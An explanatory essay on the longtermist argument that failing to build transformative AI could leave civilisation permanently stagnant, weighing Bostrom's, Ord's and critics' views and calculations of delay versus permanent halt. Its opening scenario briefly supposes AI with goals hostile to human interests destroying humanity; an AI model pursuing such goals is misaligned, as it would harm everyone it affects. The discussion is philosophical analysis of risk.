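# Is advanced AI needed to avoid a permanently stunted civilisation?

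## The argument and its premises

Transformative AI is AI able to do most of the work, including research, that drives economic and scientific change. Most writing about its effect on humanity's long-run prospects concerns the harm it might do, through misuse, social upheaval, or systems that pursue goals nobody intended. A smaller literature concerns the opposite worry, that humanity might never build such AI, or might ban it permanently, and then stay roughly where it is for the rest of its history. Some writers think this would be nearly as bad as extinction.

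The argument comes from longtermism, the view that effects on the very long-run future matter greatly to what we should do now. The organisers of the *Essays on Longtermism Competition*, a 2025 essay contest, went further, calling improving the long-term future "a key moral priority of our time". Longtermists usually assume that future people count morally, that there could be enormously many of them, and that people alive today can affect how things go for them. On those assumptions, the worst events are existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have achieved.

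Permanence is essential to the definition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told UnHerd in November 2023 that the collapse of our civilisation might not qualify, because another could arise hundreds or thousands of years later. A global surveillance dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might qualify. It would be an example of lock-in, a state of the world, good or bad, that becomes practically impossible to change for a very long time. The argument about AI concerns permanent stagnation, which Bostrom also classifies as an existential risk. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, the condition of having nearly all the important capabilities that technology could provide.

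### Two futures compared

The plainest recent version of the argument, from October 2025, compares two futures. In one, AI with goals hostile to human interests destroys humanity this century, and the value of the future is zero. In the other, people decide that AI is too dangerous and never build it. Their descendants never settle other star systems. They live on Earth for perhaps another 100,000 years, about as well off as people are now, until a supervolcano or an asteroid wipes them out. On the argument's assumption, this second future has about one billionth of the value that was possible.

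A billionth of the possible value may still be a great deal, but the argument is about how much is lost compared with a future that goes well. Let *V* be all the value that was possible, and take as an example a civilisation that achieves half of it. Compared with that civilisation, extinction loses 0.5*V* and stagnation loses 0.5*V* minus a billionth of *V*, which is 99.9999998% as much. The exact fraction hardly matters. If stagnation preserved a thousandth of the possible value, a million times the assumed amount, the loss would still be 99.8% of the loss from extinction.

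The billionth is a stipulation. A population of eight billion over 100,000 years adds up to roughly 8 × 10¹⁴ years of human life. For that to be a billionth of the total, the total must be worth about 8 × 10²³ such years. A billion years on Earth at today's population would supply only 8 × 10¹⁸. So the figure requires a civilisation that spreads far beyond one planet, or lives enormously better than ours, or both.

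The argument also assumes a particular way of adding up wellbeing. On the total view, the best outcome has the largest sum of wellbeing across everyone who will ever live, so it matters greatly if many people never exist because civilisation stalled. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on particular people, often those already alive. Extinction this century would then be much worse than stagnation, because it would cut short the lives of many people now living, while stagnation would let them live out ordinary lives.

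### From the comparison to a policy

Proponents expect a world without AI to stagnate, partly because technological maturity involves scientific projects that could take unaided humans millennia. They add that managing biotechnology, deflecting asteroids and preventing ecological collapse may demand more foresight and coordination than people can manage alone. Interstellar settlement would bring further problems, from running self-replicating probes to governing societies separated by light years, and they think solving these almost certainly requires autonomous machines. They conclude that without AI, a good future is too unlikely to plan on, though they do not claim that it requires all of these achievements.

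Getting from there to advice about AI research takes several more steps, and proponents often leave some of them unstated. The full argument is as follows.

1. A civilisation that stops advancing for good loses almost all the value it could have had.
2. Without transformative AI, progress would stop short of technological maturity.
3. The halt would last: no later generation would build the AI that this one declined to build, or find another way forward.
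4. Standing still is not safe. A halted civilisation remains exposed to natural disasters and to the dangerous technologies it already has.
5. More AI research now makes a permanent halt less likely.
6. This gain outweighs the dangers that AI itself brings, including whatever extra danger comes from building it sooner.

Therefore, AI research should go faster now.

The claims about value, progress and permanence are enough to make never building AI an existential catastrophe, but they don't imply that it must be built soon. A civilisation that built AI in 2400 would escape the catastrophe as surely as one that built it in 2030, provided it survived until then. The claim that standing still is dangerous gives some reason to hurry, since something else may go wrong in each year of waiting. Bostrom made this point to UnHerd about a proposal to wait a thousand years, saying that our civilisation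 is unlikely to stay on track for that long. But the case for faster research today also needs the last two premises, which concern politics and engineering more than the value of the far future.

The October 2025 version recommends counting the risk of stagnation as a downside of any pause or moratorium, and advancing beneficial AI while building safeguards against harmful AI. It does not draw the full conclusion.

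### Three conclusions that people draw

People who accept some or all of these premises come away with different recommendations:

- **Build AI eventually.** At some point humanity should develop transformative AI.
- **Do not block it for ever.** No government, treaty or taboo should put AI permanently out of reach.
- **Go faster now.** AI research should proceed more quickly than it otherwise would.

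Anyone who wants humanity to build AI eventually must also oppose a permanent block on it. But someone unsure whether AI will ever be safe enough to build can also oppose a permanent block, because they think later generations will know more and should be free to choose.

Even if humanity should eventually build advanced AI, it doesn't follow that it should build it faster now. The inference fails in ordinary circumstances, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that building AI today carries a 20% chance of existential catastrophe, and that fifty years of safety research would cut this to 5%. Suppose also that all other causes together carry a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe each year. Building today then gives an 80% chance of a great future. Waiting fifty years gives about a 90.4% chance (0.999⁵⁰ × 0.95), since humanity must survive both the wait and the launch. Never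 building AI gives practically no chance. Under these assumptions, humanity should build AI after waiting fifty years.

The result can reverse if we also assume that the fifty-year pause might become a permanent ban. Once the probability of that passes about 11.5%, waiting offers less than an 80% chance of a great future, and building today becomes the better choice. This calculation leaves out any losses from the delay itself. Two people who agree about how terrible permanent stagnation would be can therefore disagree about whether to build now, because one thinks pauses tend to end and the other thinks they tend to become permanent.

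### Who argues for which

Some of the people most alarmed by AI still support building it eventually. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* they write that they would consider it "a great tragedy" if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. They oppose racing to build them because they expect a rushed attempt to destroy the benefits along with everything else. The treaty they propose has no end date, but Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that they seem to favour building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, after some presumably very long delay.

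Others have a much shorter delay in mind. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July 2026 plan for the United States, China and the other major powers to agree on a "verified slowdown". Companies in several countries would still develop advanced AI, but they would scale up their systems over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

The best-known warning against a permanent block on AI is Bostrom's. In the 2023 interview he said that every path to a really great future ultimately leads through machine superintelligence, and that never developing advanced AI would be tragic. He had begun to worry about a "permafrost", in which AI became so stigmatised that something close to a permanent ban followed. He thought this was unlikely, but more likely than it had been a year earlier. He also said that AI was more dangerous than most people realised and that the world should worry about it somewhat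 more than it did. He feared that concern might overshoot the right level, but he did not present this as a reason to speed up AI development.

In many of the cases he models in his 2026 paper, Bostrom does favour developing superintelligence quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, but on different grounds. He takes a person-affecting perspective, leaving the interests of possible future generations for later work. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them. Bostrom therefore likens building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Readers need not care about interstellar settlement to accept this argument, and believing that permanent stagnation would be a catastrophe does not commit them to it.

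*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), is the most widely read case for acceleration, and it also combines long-run and present-day reasons. Andreessen calls stagnation an enemy and embraces "accelerationism", which he defines as the deliberate propulsion of technological development. His long-run passages come close to several of the premises above. He writes that societies "grow or die", and that technology is the only perpetual source of growth because population growth and natural resources have limits. He also writes that the human population could pass 50 billion, and go far beyond that as people settle other planets, and that technology's highest purpose is to help life flourish on Earth and "in the stars".

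These passages concern technology in general. Andreessen's specific objection to slowing AI is near-term deaths from car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire. He writes that any deceleration of AI "will cost lives", and he calls the resulting preventable deaths "a form of murder". He does not make the comparison that the sixth premise requires, between the chance of a permanent halt and the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. The manifesto lists "existential risk" as one name for what he regards as a six-decade campaign of demoralisation against technology.

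Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, also starts from stagnation, but mostly on a scale of decades. *The Billionaires Are Abandoning Humanity* (Heer, 2025) is a hostile account of Thiel's June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*. It reports Thiel's view that the West entered a long stagnation in the 1970s, with slower growth, fewer world-changing discoveries and a general cultural malaise. When Douthat asked whether the human race should survive, Thiel hesitated at length, said yes, and then spoke of technology overcoming death. That hope concerns the distant future, but people alive today could share in it, so it does not depend on counting future generations.

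Thiel comes nearest to a worry about lock-in when he talks about government. In a conversation that the Hoover Institution recorded in October 2024, he granted that technologies such as AI are dangerous but said that "it's even more dangerous not to do them". He argued that people in a society with zero growth fight bitterly over a fixed amount of wealth, and that such a society drifts towards totalitarian rule. He also argued that stopping AI everywhere would take a world state able to monitor every keystroke, and that nothing outside it could check its power. He made a more immediate case to *The Spectator* in *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’* (2025). He disliked much about the AI boom, including the concentration of its returns in a few large companies, but said that if society has "no other vector of growth" it would be out of its mind to refuse this one.

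Thiel also expects less from AI than the argument requires. *EA as Antichrist*, a commentary on his views from the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him placing AI at roughly the scale of the internet in the late 1990s. He values it because he sees so little progress elsewhere, and he doubts that it will be enough to end the stagnation.

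## What a permanently stunted civilisation is

### Bostrom's three classifications

Bostrom wrote about stalled civilisations long before he worried about an AI "permafrost". *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) divides existential catastrophes into four groups. In a "bang", intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster. In a "crunch", human life continues, but humanity can never develop into "posthumanity", a condition far beyond present human limits. In a "shriek", humanity reaches posthumanity but achieves only a narrow range of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually and permanently loses the things we value.

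Bostrom called a stalled civilisation a crunch and suggested several ways it might come about. A cataclysm might destroy modern technology after people had used up the easily reached coal, oil and minerals, so that the survivors could not rebuild it. A fundamentalist religious or ecological movement might take over the world, halt progress, and use surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt. Reaching posthumanity might also be too hard. Overall, he thought a crunch much less likely than a bang. He advised readers not to let it dominate their thinking, but to reconsider it if technological and economic development slowed substantially.

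In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) regrouped humanity's possible futures into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. By his rough definition, a civilisation is posthuman if it meets any one of several conditions, such as a population above a trillion, a life expectancy above 500 years, or psychological suffering having become rare. On a plateau, technology either stays near its current level permanently or advances for a while and then levels off before the civilisation becomes posthuman.

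He found both kinds of plateau implausible. Permanent stasis near the current level would break with long-established trends, and he could already foresee advances, such as the control of ageing, that would give people important new capacities. A later levelling-off would need a cause, and he found each candidate weak. Difficulty alone would rarely be enough, because even a long series of feasible steps can eventually be completed. A barrier of sheer complexity would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI alike. Deliberate renunciation would have to overcome the momentum of research, reach every country and underground group, and last for tens of thousands of years and beyond. It would also have to work without tools such as global mind control, which might themselves transform the human condition. These arguments fit the broader Technological Completion Conjecture, which he proposed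 in the same paper. It states that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

Recurrent collapse seemed to him to need a delicately balanced mechanism that would bring down every advanced civilisation, however well prepared, but never kill everyone. He had also grown more doubtful that a single collapse would cause permanent ruin. In 2002 he had suggested depleted resources as a possible cause, but in 2009 he wrote that it was hard to think of a plausible collapse that people would survive but never recover from.

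The term "permanent stagnation" comes from Nick Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. *Democratising Risk* (2021), a critique of the field by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, sets out the paper's four classes of existential risk. Humanity may go extinct before reaching technological maturity, which is roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. It may survive but never reach maturity, reach it in an irredeemably flawed way, or reach it and then fall into ruin. Permanent stagnation is the second of these classes, and its three subclasses are unrecovered collapse, recurrent collapse and plateauing.

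The 2013 standard is much harder to meet than the 2009 one. A civilisation of two trillion people that levelled off permanently at a hundredth of the productivity physics allows would be posthuman by the 2009 standard but stagnant by the 2013 standard. Few people would call it stunted in the ordinary sense. Whether a civilisation has stagnated is therefore a separate question from how much it has lost, and stagnation is an existential catastrophe only if the loss is drastic.

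### Ord on giving up technology

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts these catastrophes by the outcome they make permanent: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value. He does not list stagnation as a separate class. A permanent loss of civilisation clearly meets his definition. Ord told the Los Angeles Review of Books that being reduced to foraging for ever would drastically narrow humanity's potential.

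A halt that leaves civilisation intact is harder to classify. Ord puts it among the dystopias that people might willingly choose. One of his examples is a world that renounces all further technological progress, which he thinks guarantees that natural risks will eventually destroy it. Elsewhere in the book he writes that "forever preserving humanity as it is now may also squander our legacy". The first reason is about how long such a world would last, and the second is about how good it could have been. Both are objections to giving up technological progress permanently, not to pausing it. "Dystopia" is also an odd word for a world whose people may be free and content, and whose only failing is that it could have lasted longer or become much better.

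### Telling stagnation from its neighbours

A temporary slowdown is not an existential catastrophe. In 2002 Bostrom classed even a worldwide "dark ages" as endurable, provided it ended. But nobody living through a halt can know whether it will end. The philosopher Hilary Greaves raises this problem in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), using the example of a totalitarian takeover. Someone judging the takeover soon afterwards could not be certain that the regime would last, so if existential catastrophe were defined by the value actually lost, they could not say whether one had happened.

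Greaves leans towards a definition based on expected value, meaning the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. Suppose a new ban on AI has a 5% chance of lasting for ever, and that a permanent ban would lose nearly all of the future's value. Leaving aside any loss from delay, the ban then removes about 5% of the future's expected value. That is a serious loss, but far from the near-total loss that "catastrophe" suggests. If the chance that the ban would last for ever later rose to 95%, "catastrophe" would fit.

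Collapse followed by recovery doesn't count either. As Bostrom pointed out in 2009, every collapse in history has been local, and other societies carried on. Even a global collapse would be only a setback if people eventually rebuilt. Recurrent collapse is a borderline case, because civilisation does recover each time but then collapses again.

Some stable dystopias are stagnant and others are not, and a stagnant society may also be kind and well run. Bostrom imagined a world government that freezes technology, which he classed as a crunch. He also imagined an intolerant regime that has posthuman technology but allows only a small part of the good it could do, which he classed as a shriek. Both regimes may be equally oppressive, but only the first has stagnated.

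The second regime is an example of a technologically mature civilisation that uses its powers badly. The difference between this and stagnation is the most important distinction for the argument about AI, because advanced AI might remedy stagnation but could also bring about a mature civilisation that serves bad ends.

### Three hard cases

Suppose that a just and happy society stays at today's technology for 500 million years. It never reaches technological maturity, so by the 2013 definition it has stagnated. The size of the loss depends on what we compare this future with. In Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the value of the future is its average value per year multiplied by the number of years it lasts. With eight billion people, this society would have 4 × 10¹⁸ years of human life, 5,000 times as many as in the 100,000-year future in the October 2025 argument.

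The figure of 4 × 10¹⁸ is still only one part in 200,000 of the total that argument assumes. The contented society does better when compared with the best future for people who never leave Earth, which Ord expects to remain habitable for roughly another billion years. If the population were the same and lives could be no better, the society would achieve half of what was possible. If lives could be ten times better throughout, it would achieve a twentieth. Whether it counts as a near-total loss or a moderate one therefore depends on whether we include other planets and how much better we think life could get.

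A civilisation could also stay stunted by choice, if each generation is free to resume technological development but declines. The outcome would be the same as if a tyrant had permanently prevented development, but no event would destroy humanity's potential, because the option would stay open until the end. A definition that required such an event would miss this case. Greaves suggests that loss of potential, properly understood, amounts to loss of expected value. The size of the loss at any time would then depend on how likely later generations are to choose differently.

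**Very slow growth.** Suppose instead that technology, measured by output per person, improves by 0.001% a year. Output per person then doubles about every 69,000 years. It reaches 2.7 times today's level after 100,000 years and about 22,000 times after a million. Most of that increase comes from compounding. If each year added a fixed 0.001% of today's level, output per person would be only 11 times today's level after a million years.

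Bostrom allows for a slow, gradual climb into posthumanity, so a society that kept growing for long enough would not have stagnated. He notes that for most of human history technology developed too slowly for anyone to notice. Growth sped up once farming began. He puts the world's population at about 5 million ten thousand years ago and 200 million in the year 1, which implies growth of roughly 0.05% a year, some fifty times the rate supposed here. But the society has to survive the climb. If it lasts only 100,000 years, its history will look almost exactly like a plateau. Whether it has stagnated therefore depends on how long it lasts as well as how fast it grows.

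**A ban on AI alone.** The last world bans AI but keeps advancing in everything else. It has a good chance of not counting as permanently stunted by Bostrom's 2009 standard, since medicine that extended life expectancy beyond 500 years would be enough. The 2013 standard is more demanding. By that standard, this world has stagnated if only AI could bring a civilisation close to the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature, even if its people live for centuries and have settled Mars. It has not stagnated if another route, such as greatly enhanced human minds, could get it there.

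Technological maturity concerns what a civilisation is able to do, and Bostrom notes that a civilisation may obtain a capability and never use it. A society that knew how to build advanced AI but chose not to might count as mature in that respect. Bostrom also expects neglected technologies to become easier to develop as general science and instruments improve, until even a tiny effort succeeds. If he is right, a ban on AI alone would become harder to maintain as the rest of science advanced. A permanent ban on AI would therefore mean permanent stagnation only if progress elsewhere also stopped or if nothing else could do AI's work.

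### Whether the concept assumes an ideal of growth

Cremer and Kemp object to Bostrom's whole scheme. They argue that the field's dominant "techno-utopian approach" rests on three beliefs that few people hold together: transhumanism (the view that it would be valuable to explore modes of life beyond the human), total utilitarianism (the view that we should create as much wellbeing as possible), and a strong form of longtermism. Together, these beliefs make anything less than a maximally developed future a failure. Their best example is a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's scheme classifies both this future and extinction in a nuclear war as existential catastrophes.

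The historical part of the charge is sound. Bostrom's 2002 definition of a crunch refers directly to posthumanity, and Beard and Torres's *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* also describes the field's first wave as explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian. As evidence that few people share these beliefs, Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family of moral theories that includes utilitarianism. They accept that an unpopular view may still be correct, but they argue that a small group with unusual values should not decide which risks everyone else must run.

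The comparison with nuclear war is less decisive than it looks, because two outcomes can belong to the same class without being equally bad. Someone could use Bostrom's categories and still think the peaceful billion years vastly better than extinction. But the comparison does work against people who argue that failing to build AI would be nearly as bad as extinction.

Defenders can reply that the concept doesn't need transhumanism or the total view. Greaves considers defining an existential catastrophe as the loss of a large fraction of the future's value, which leaves each reader to decide what is valuable. She adds that even people who doubt that extinction would be very bad would probably find the general idea useful, for example to describe a permanent totalitarian takeover, though they would need a benchmark other than extinction. The framework in Ord's chapter can also accommodate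 equality, knowledge, art or the environment, as well as several views about population, but it doesn't cover rights or unbreakable rules.

Suppose, for example, that only the average quality of life at each time matters, so that extra people add nothing, and that better technology could make lives ten times better. A civilisation that stayed at today's level would then miss out on 90% of the possible value in every year of its existence, even if nobody ever left Earth. Ord gives some reason to think that large improvements are possible. Our best experiences are far better than our average ones, so lives with more of them would be far better too.

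But the reply works only for people who think the missing value depends on technology. Someone who believes a good life consists mainly of justice, friendship and virtue may think a society with today's tools could already achieve most of what matters. They would call a civilisation stunted if it stayed unjust for ever, even if it settled many planets. In the book version of their critique, Cremer and Kemp (2024) make this point against Ord. They write that he leaves "potential" undefined but dwells on expansion into space in his last chapter. They add that he treats a permanent return to life without agriculture as a catastrophe, without explaining why people who prize freedom or equality should agree.

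Cremer and Kemp also find a circularity in Ord's plan. Ord wants humanity to reduce existential risk to a low level first, and only then to hold a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. But if we don't yet know what our potential is, we can't be sure what threatens it. Cremer and Kemp concede that some events would remove many plausibly good options at once, which partly answers the objection. A permanent halt to technology is arguably one of these events, so people who are unsure what the best future looks like have a reason to avoid it. But the strength of that reason depends on how good the lost options are, which is a question of values.

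Cremer and Kemp are right that failing to reach technological maturity is not bad by definition, so anyone who calls it a catastrophe needs a separate argument about what has been lost. The reply shows that this argument need not assume trillions of people or the appeal of posthuman life. It does have to identify large improvements that only further technology can bring, and the most widely acceptable examples are medical. Even a just and contented society, held at today's technology, would keep losing people to cancer and dementia for all of its 500 million years. Those losses are a strong reason to want medicine to advance, but they are a reason to settle the galaxy only for people who also think that a larger population makes the future better.

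## Arriving late compared with never arriving

A fifty-year pause in medical research means fifty extra years of deaths from cancer and dementia, while a permanent halt means such deaths continue for as long as the society lasts. The size of this difference matters to the argument about AI, because someone who confuses a pause with a permanent halt may treat every year of delay as a small step towards catastrophe.

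### The cost of each second

Bostrom (2003) began *Astronomical Waste* by describing stars as "illuminating and heating empty rooms" when an advanced civilisation could use their energy to support people living good lives. Each year humanity takes to develop the necessary technology is a year in which those people do not exist.

Bostrom estimated how many lives are lost through delay. The Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. With technologies that engineers have already outlined, a civilisation might get 10⁴² computing operations a second from each star. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ operations a second, and Bostrom assumed that a computer simulating a brain in enough detail would have human experiences. Each star could then support 10²⁵ minds, and the supercluster 10³⁸. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay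 means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. For readers who doubt that computers could have experiences, Bostrom made a second estimate with ten billion biological humans around each star, which gives a loss of more than ten trillion lives a second.

On the total view, the world misses out on value when a good life never happens. Bringing the settlement of the supercluster forward by a single second would therefore do more good than almost any philanthropist could. This holds even without accepting utilitarianism in full, as long as some important part of what is good adds up across people and does not count for much less because it comes later.

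Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters far more than developing technology quickly. The loss from each second of delay is huge because the civilisation would be huge, but it is a tiny fraction of what is at stake because galaxies last for billions of years. If a settled supercluster flourished at a steady level for one billion years, a year's delay would lose one billionth of the total. Cutting the chance of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would gain one hundredth of the total, as much as ten million years of delay would lose. Since galaxies last longer than a billion years, Bostrom estimated that a one-point reduction is worth a delay of "over 10 million years".

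The case for patience is even stronger if survival is doubtful, because a delay then postpones a future that may never come. If humanity has only a 50% chance of surviving, raising that chance by one percentage point is worth a delay of twenty million years in the same example. The delays that people can actually influence last for years or decades, so Bostrom advised utilitarians to make reducing existential risk their first four priorities.

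Bostrom aimed to maximise the probability that people eventually settle the universe, and a permanent ban on the technology they need would prevent this as surely as extinction would. Both sides of the argument about AI can therefore judge a pause by its effect on that probability. A pause raises it by making AI safer, but reduces it to zero if the pause becomes permanent. The length of the wait hardly matters in itself, although it matters much more on a person-affecting view, because people now alive may die before the wait is over.

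### How quickly the reachable universe shrinks

Delay also reduces the number of galaxies a civilisation could ever reach. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so each year some galaxies become too distant for even light sent from Earth to reach. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calls the region we can still influence the "affectable universe". It has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies.

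The radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Since volume depends on the cube of the radius, the proportional loss of volume is three times as large, at 3 ÷ 16.5 billion. That is one part in 5.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one in 5 billion. In absolute terms we lose about three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second. For longer delays, Ord's estimates leave these shares of the galaxies still within reach:

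| Delay before setting out | Share of galaxies still reachable |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 99.98% |
| 100 million years | 98% |
| 1 billion years | 80% |
| 10 billion years | 20% |
| 150 billion years | 0.0000003% |

After 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group remain within reach, because gravity holds them together. The other percentages are much the same for any spacecraft travelling at 2% of the speed of light or faster.

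In *The precipice*, Ord grants that the receding galaxies might seem to call for a "grand strategy of haste", but he thinks the relative loss is what matters. A year of preparation is worthwhile if it improves the civilisation's chance of surviving until launch by one part in 5 billion. A fifty-year pause loses one part in 100 million of the reachable galaxies, while a civilisation that never sets out loses all of them except its own.

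These figures assume the standard model of cosmology, in which the dark energy that drives the expansion keeps a constant density. Measurements fit that model to within about 10% but do not rule out the alternatives. If the density grew over time, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms, and a civilisation might have much less time than Ord supposes. If the expansion stopped accelerating, there might be no limit on how many galaxies people could reach, and they would lose even less by waiting.

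Ord also gives a reason to think Bostrom's picture of wasted starlight exaggerates the loss. Stars will turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light over their whole lives, whereas a civilisation that dropped matter into black holes might release 5.7% of its mass as usable energy. If engineers could ever do this, most of a galaxy's usable energy would still be available to a civilisation that arrived late. The civilisation might even prefer to wait, since computers can use less energy in a colder universe, although physicists dispute how much it would gain.

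Cosmic waste therefore gives almost no reason to hurry. The chance that something goes wrong during the wait could give a much stronger one. The earlier example of a fifty-year pause assumed a 0.1% yearly chance of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. The expected loss each year from that risk alone is five million times the loss from receding galaxies.

### Value as the area under a curve

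The astronomical figures assume a civilisation that spreads between galaxies, but the difference between arriving late and never arriving does not depend on that assumption. Ord offers a more general way to measure it, which plots the value humanity produces per year, *v*(*t*), as a curve from the present to the end of humanity. The area under the curve is the total value of the future.

An advancement means reaching every later stage of history earlier by a fixed amount of time. On the graph, the whole future curve slides to the left. To find out what an advancement of *d* years is worth, we can divide the area into three pieces:

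- **A** is the narrow slice under the curve for the next *d* years.
- **B** is everything from then until the date when humanity would have ended.
- **C** is another narrow slice, for the *d* years that would have followed if humanity had lasted a little longer.

Without the advancement, humanity gets the value of the next *d* years (A) plus the value of all the years after that (B). With it, humanity jumps to the point it would have reached in *d* years, and so skips A. The advancement's effect on the end of humanity's history depends on why humanity ends.

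Suppose first that something outside human control, such as an asteroid or the death of the Sun, fixes the end date. Humanity then completes B with *d* years to spare and spends them in C, so it gets B + C instead of A + B and gains C − A. A and C are each roughly a rectangle *d* years wide. The height of C is the value per year at the end, v_end, and the height of A is the value per year today, v_now, so the gain is about (v_end − v_now)·*d*. Each of the *d* years replaces a year at today's level with a year at the final level.

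Now suppose that progress itself causes humanity's end, perhaps because scientists eventually discover a weapon that no civilisation survives. Advancing progress by *d* years then brings that discovery forward by *d* years. Humanity skips A, lives through B and never gets C, so it loses the value of A, which is about v_now·*d*. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord compares this with skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer good song overall.

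The rectangles are a good approximation as long as value changes slowly. If value changes by less than 5% a year, the estimate of each slice is within 5% for a one-year advancement. Ord suggests that an advancement that large might take something like the efforts of everyone alive for a year, and that realistic advancements are closer to days.

Delays have the opposite effects. If an outside event sets the date of humanity's end, a delay of *d* years reduces total value by (v_end − v_now)·*d*. If progress brings about the end, the same delay increases total value by v_now·*d*, because humanity spends *d* more years at today's level before the rest of its history.

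A speed-up differs from an advancement because its effect keeps growing. A society that permanently progresses 1% faster achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. This compresses the curve of value over time towards the present instead of shifting it left. Let *s* be the speed-up factor (here 1.01), and suppose humanity would otherwise last *T* years with an average value of v_avg a year. With the speed-up, the same history takes *T*/*s* years. If the end date is fixed, people spend the remaining (1 − 1/*s*)·*T* years at about the final level, v_end, and gain (v_end − v_avg)·(1 − 1/*s*)·*T*. If progress brings the end forward, they have less time at every level and lose v_avg·(1 − 1/*s*)·*T*.

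The value of a true speed-up grows with the length of the future, so it can be worth far more than an advancement. But true speed-ups are hard to find. If someone else would have made the same breakthrough later, making it now only brings it forward. Ord thinks this probably happened with farming, which people invented independently in at least five parts of the world. The phonetic alphabet is a better candidate for a lasting speed-up, since it arose only once.

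If somebody will build transformative AI sooner or later, building it this decade at most makes progress happen sooner. The whole difference between a stunted future and a flourishing one depends on the choice to build it now only if nobody else ever would.

### Which kind of end to expect

Ord thinks it very plausible that humanity's end will come from outside, and also very plausible that it will come from humanity's own progress. He does not try to settle which. Progress could bring about the end through weapons, but also by exhausting resources or through a slow decline under accumulated bureaucracy. He complains that people who argue for faster progress rarely mention the question, although the answer can determine whether faster progress is a gain or a loss.

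Ord suspects that economists overlooked this loss because many of their models run forever. In such a model, progress can skip ahead a year without anyone later losing that year, because the future never runs out. Ord finds this uncomfortably like a Ponzi scheme, in which later investors fund each payment and the debt never falls due. Economists also often give future wellbeing less weight simply because it comes later. On that assumption, faster progress may still look good, but partly because the people who lose at the end hardly count.

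An advancement can be worthwhile even when we are uncertain about how the end will come. Let *p* be the probability that an outside event fixes the date of the end. The expected gain from one year's advancement is *p*·(v_end − v_now) − (1 − *p*)·v_now, which simplifies to *p*·v_end − v_now. This is positive whenever *p* is greater than v_now/v_end. If the final years are ten times as good as the present ones, any chance of a fixed end above 10% is enough. Ord considers this a promising way to rescue the case for progress.

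*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, a newsletter essay, argues that a civilisation that destroys itself was probably confined to a few places, badly governed and short-lived. Civilisations that last until an outside event ends them are therefore likely to achieve much more, so the essay recommends acting as though we belong to one of them. It acknowledges that this conclusion could be wrong, for example if civilisations are 15 times as likely to destroy themselves as to be ended by an outside event, but the futures ended by outside events are only ten times as valuable.

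On Ord's model, though, the relevant comparison is between an advancement's possible gain and its possible loss, not between the total values of each future. The possible gain depends on how good the final years are, and the possible loss is only a year at today's level. Even at odds of 15 to 1 against a fixed end, an advancement is worthwhile if the final years are more than 16 times as good as the present. Many longtermists expect a much greater improvement, so the essay's case is stronger than its counterexample suggests, though it is still only a case for advancing everything together.

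Faster AI research would bring one technology forward while safety research, laws and moral understanding might stay where they were. Ord calls this differential progress. He points out that if advancing everything at once is bad but advancing some parts is good, advancing the other parts is probably even worse. Some writers think faster growth would lower the total risk humanity faces. That would change the calculation, but the claim requires a separate model of how risk responds to progress.

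### Late and never in one example

Suppose that humanity produces 1 unit of value a year now and 1,000 a year at the end, averages 500, and lasts for a million years. The total is 500 million units. The formulas then give these results:

| Change | Effect in units | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| One year's advancement, fixed end | +999 | 0.0002% |
| One year's advancement, progress brings the end forward | −1 | 0.0000002% |
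| Fifty years' delay, fixed end | −49,950 | 0.01% |
| Permanent 1% speed-up, fixed end | +4.95 million | 0.99% |
| One percentage point less extinction risk | +5 million | 1% |
| Staying at today's level for ever | −499 million | 99.8% |

If the danger lies in the near future and extinction would leave almost nothing of value, as in the extinction row, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth about 5,000 years of delay. That is far less than Bostrom's ten million years, mainly because this civilisation lasts for a million years instead of billions. But 5,000 years is still a hundred times as long as a fifty-year pause.

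Staying at today's level loses as much value as a delay of about 500,000 years. This figure hardly depends on how much better life could become. Suppose the value per year only doubles, from 1 to 2, with an average of 1.5. Stagnation then loses a third of the total value instead of nearly all of it, but a year's delay loses only 1 unit instead of 999. Never arriving is therefore still 500,000 times as bad as arriving a year late.

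The length of the future matters much more. If the civilisation in the original example lasted only 1,000 years, a fifty-year delay would do a tenth as much harm as permanent stagnation. People who expect humanity to have a short future therefore have more reason to worry about delay than those who expect it to last millions of years.

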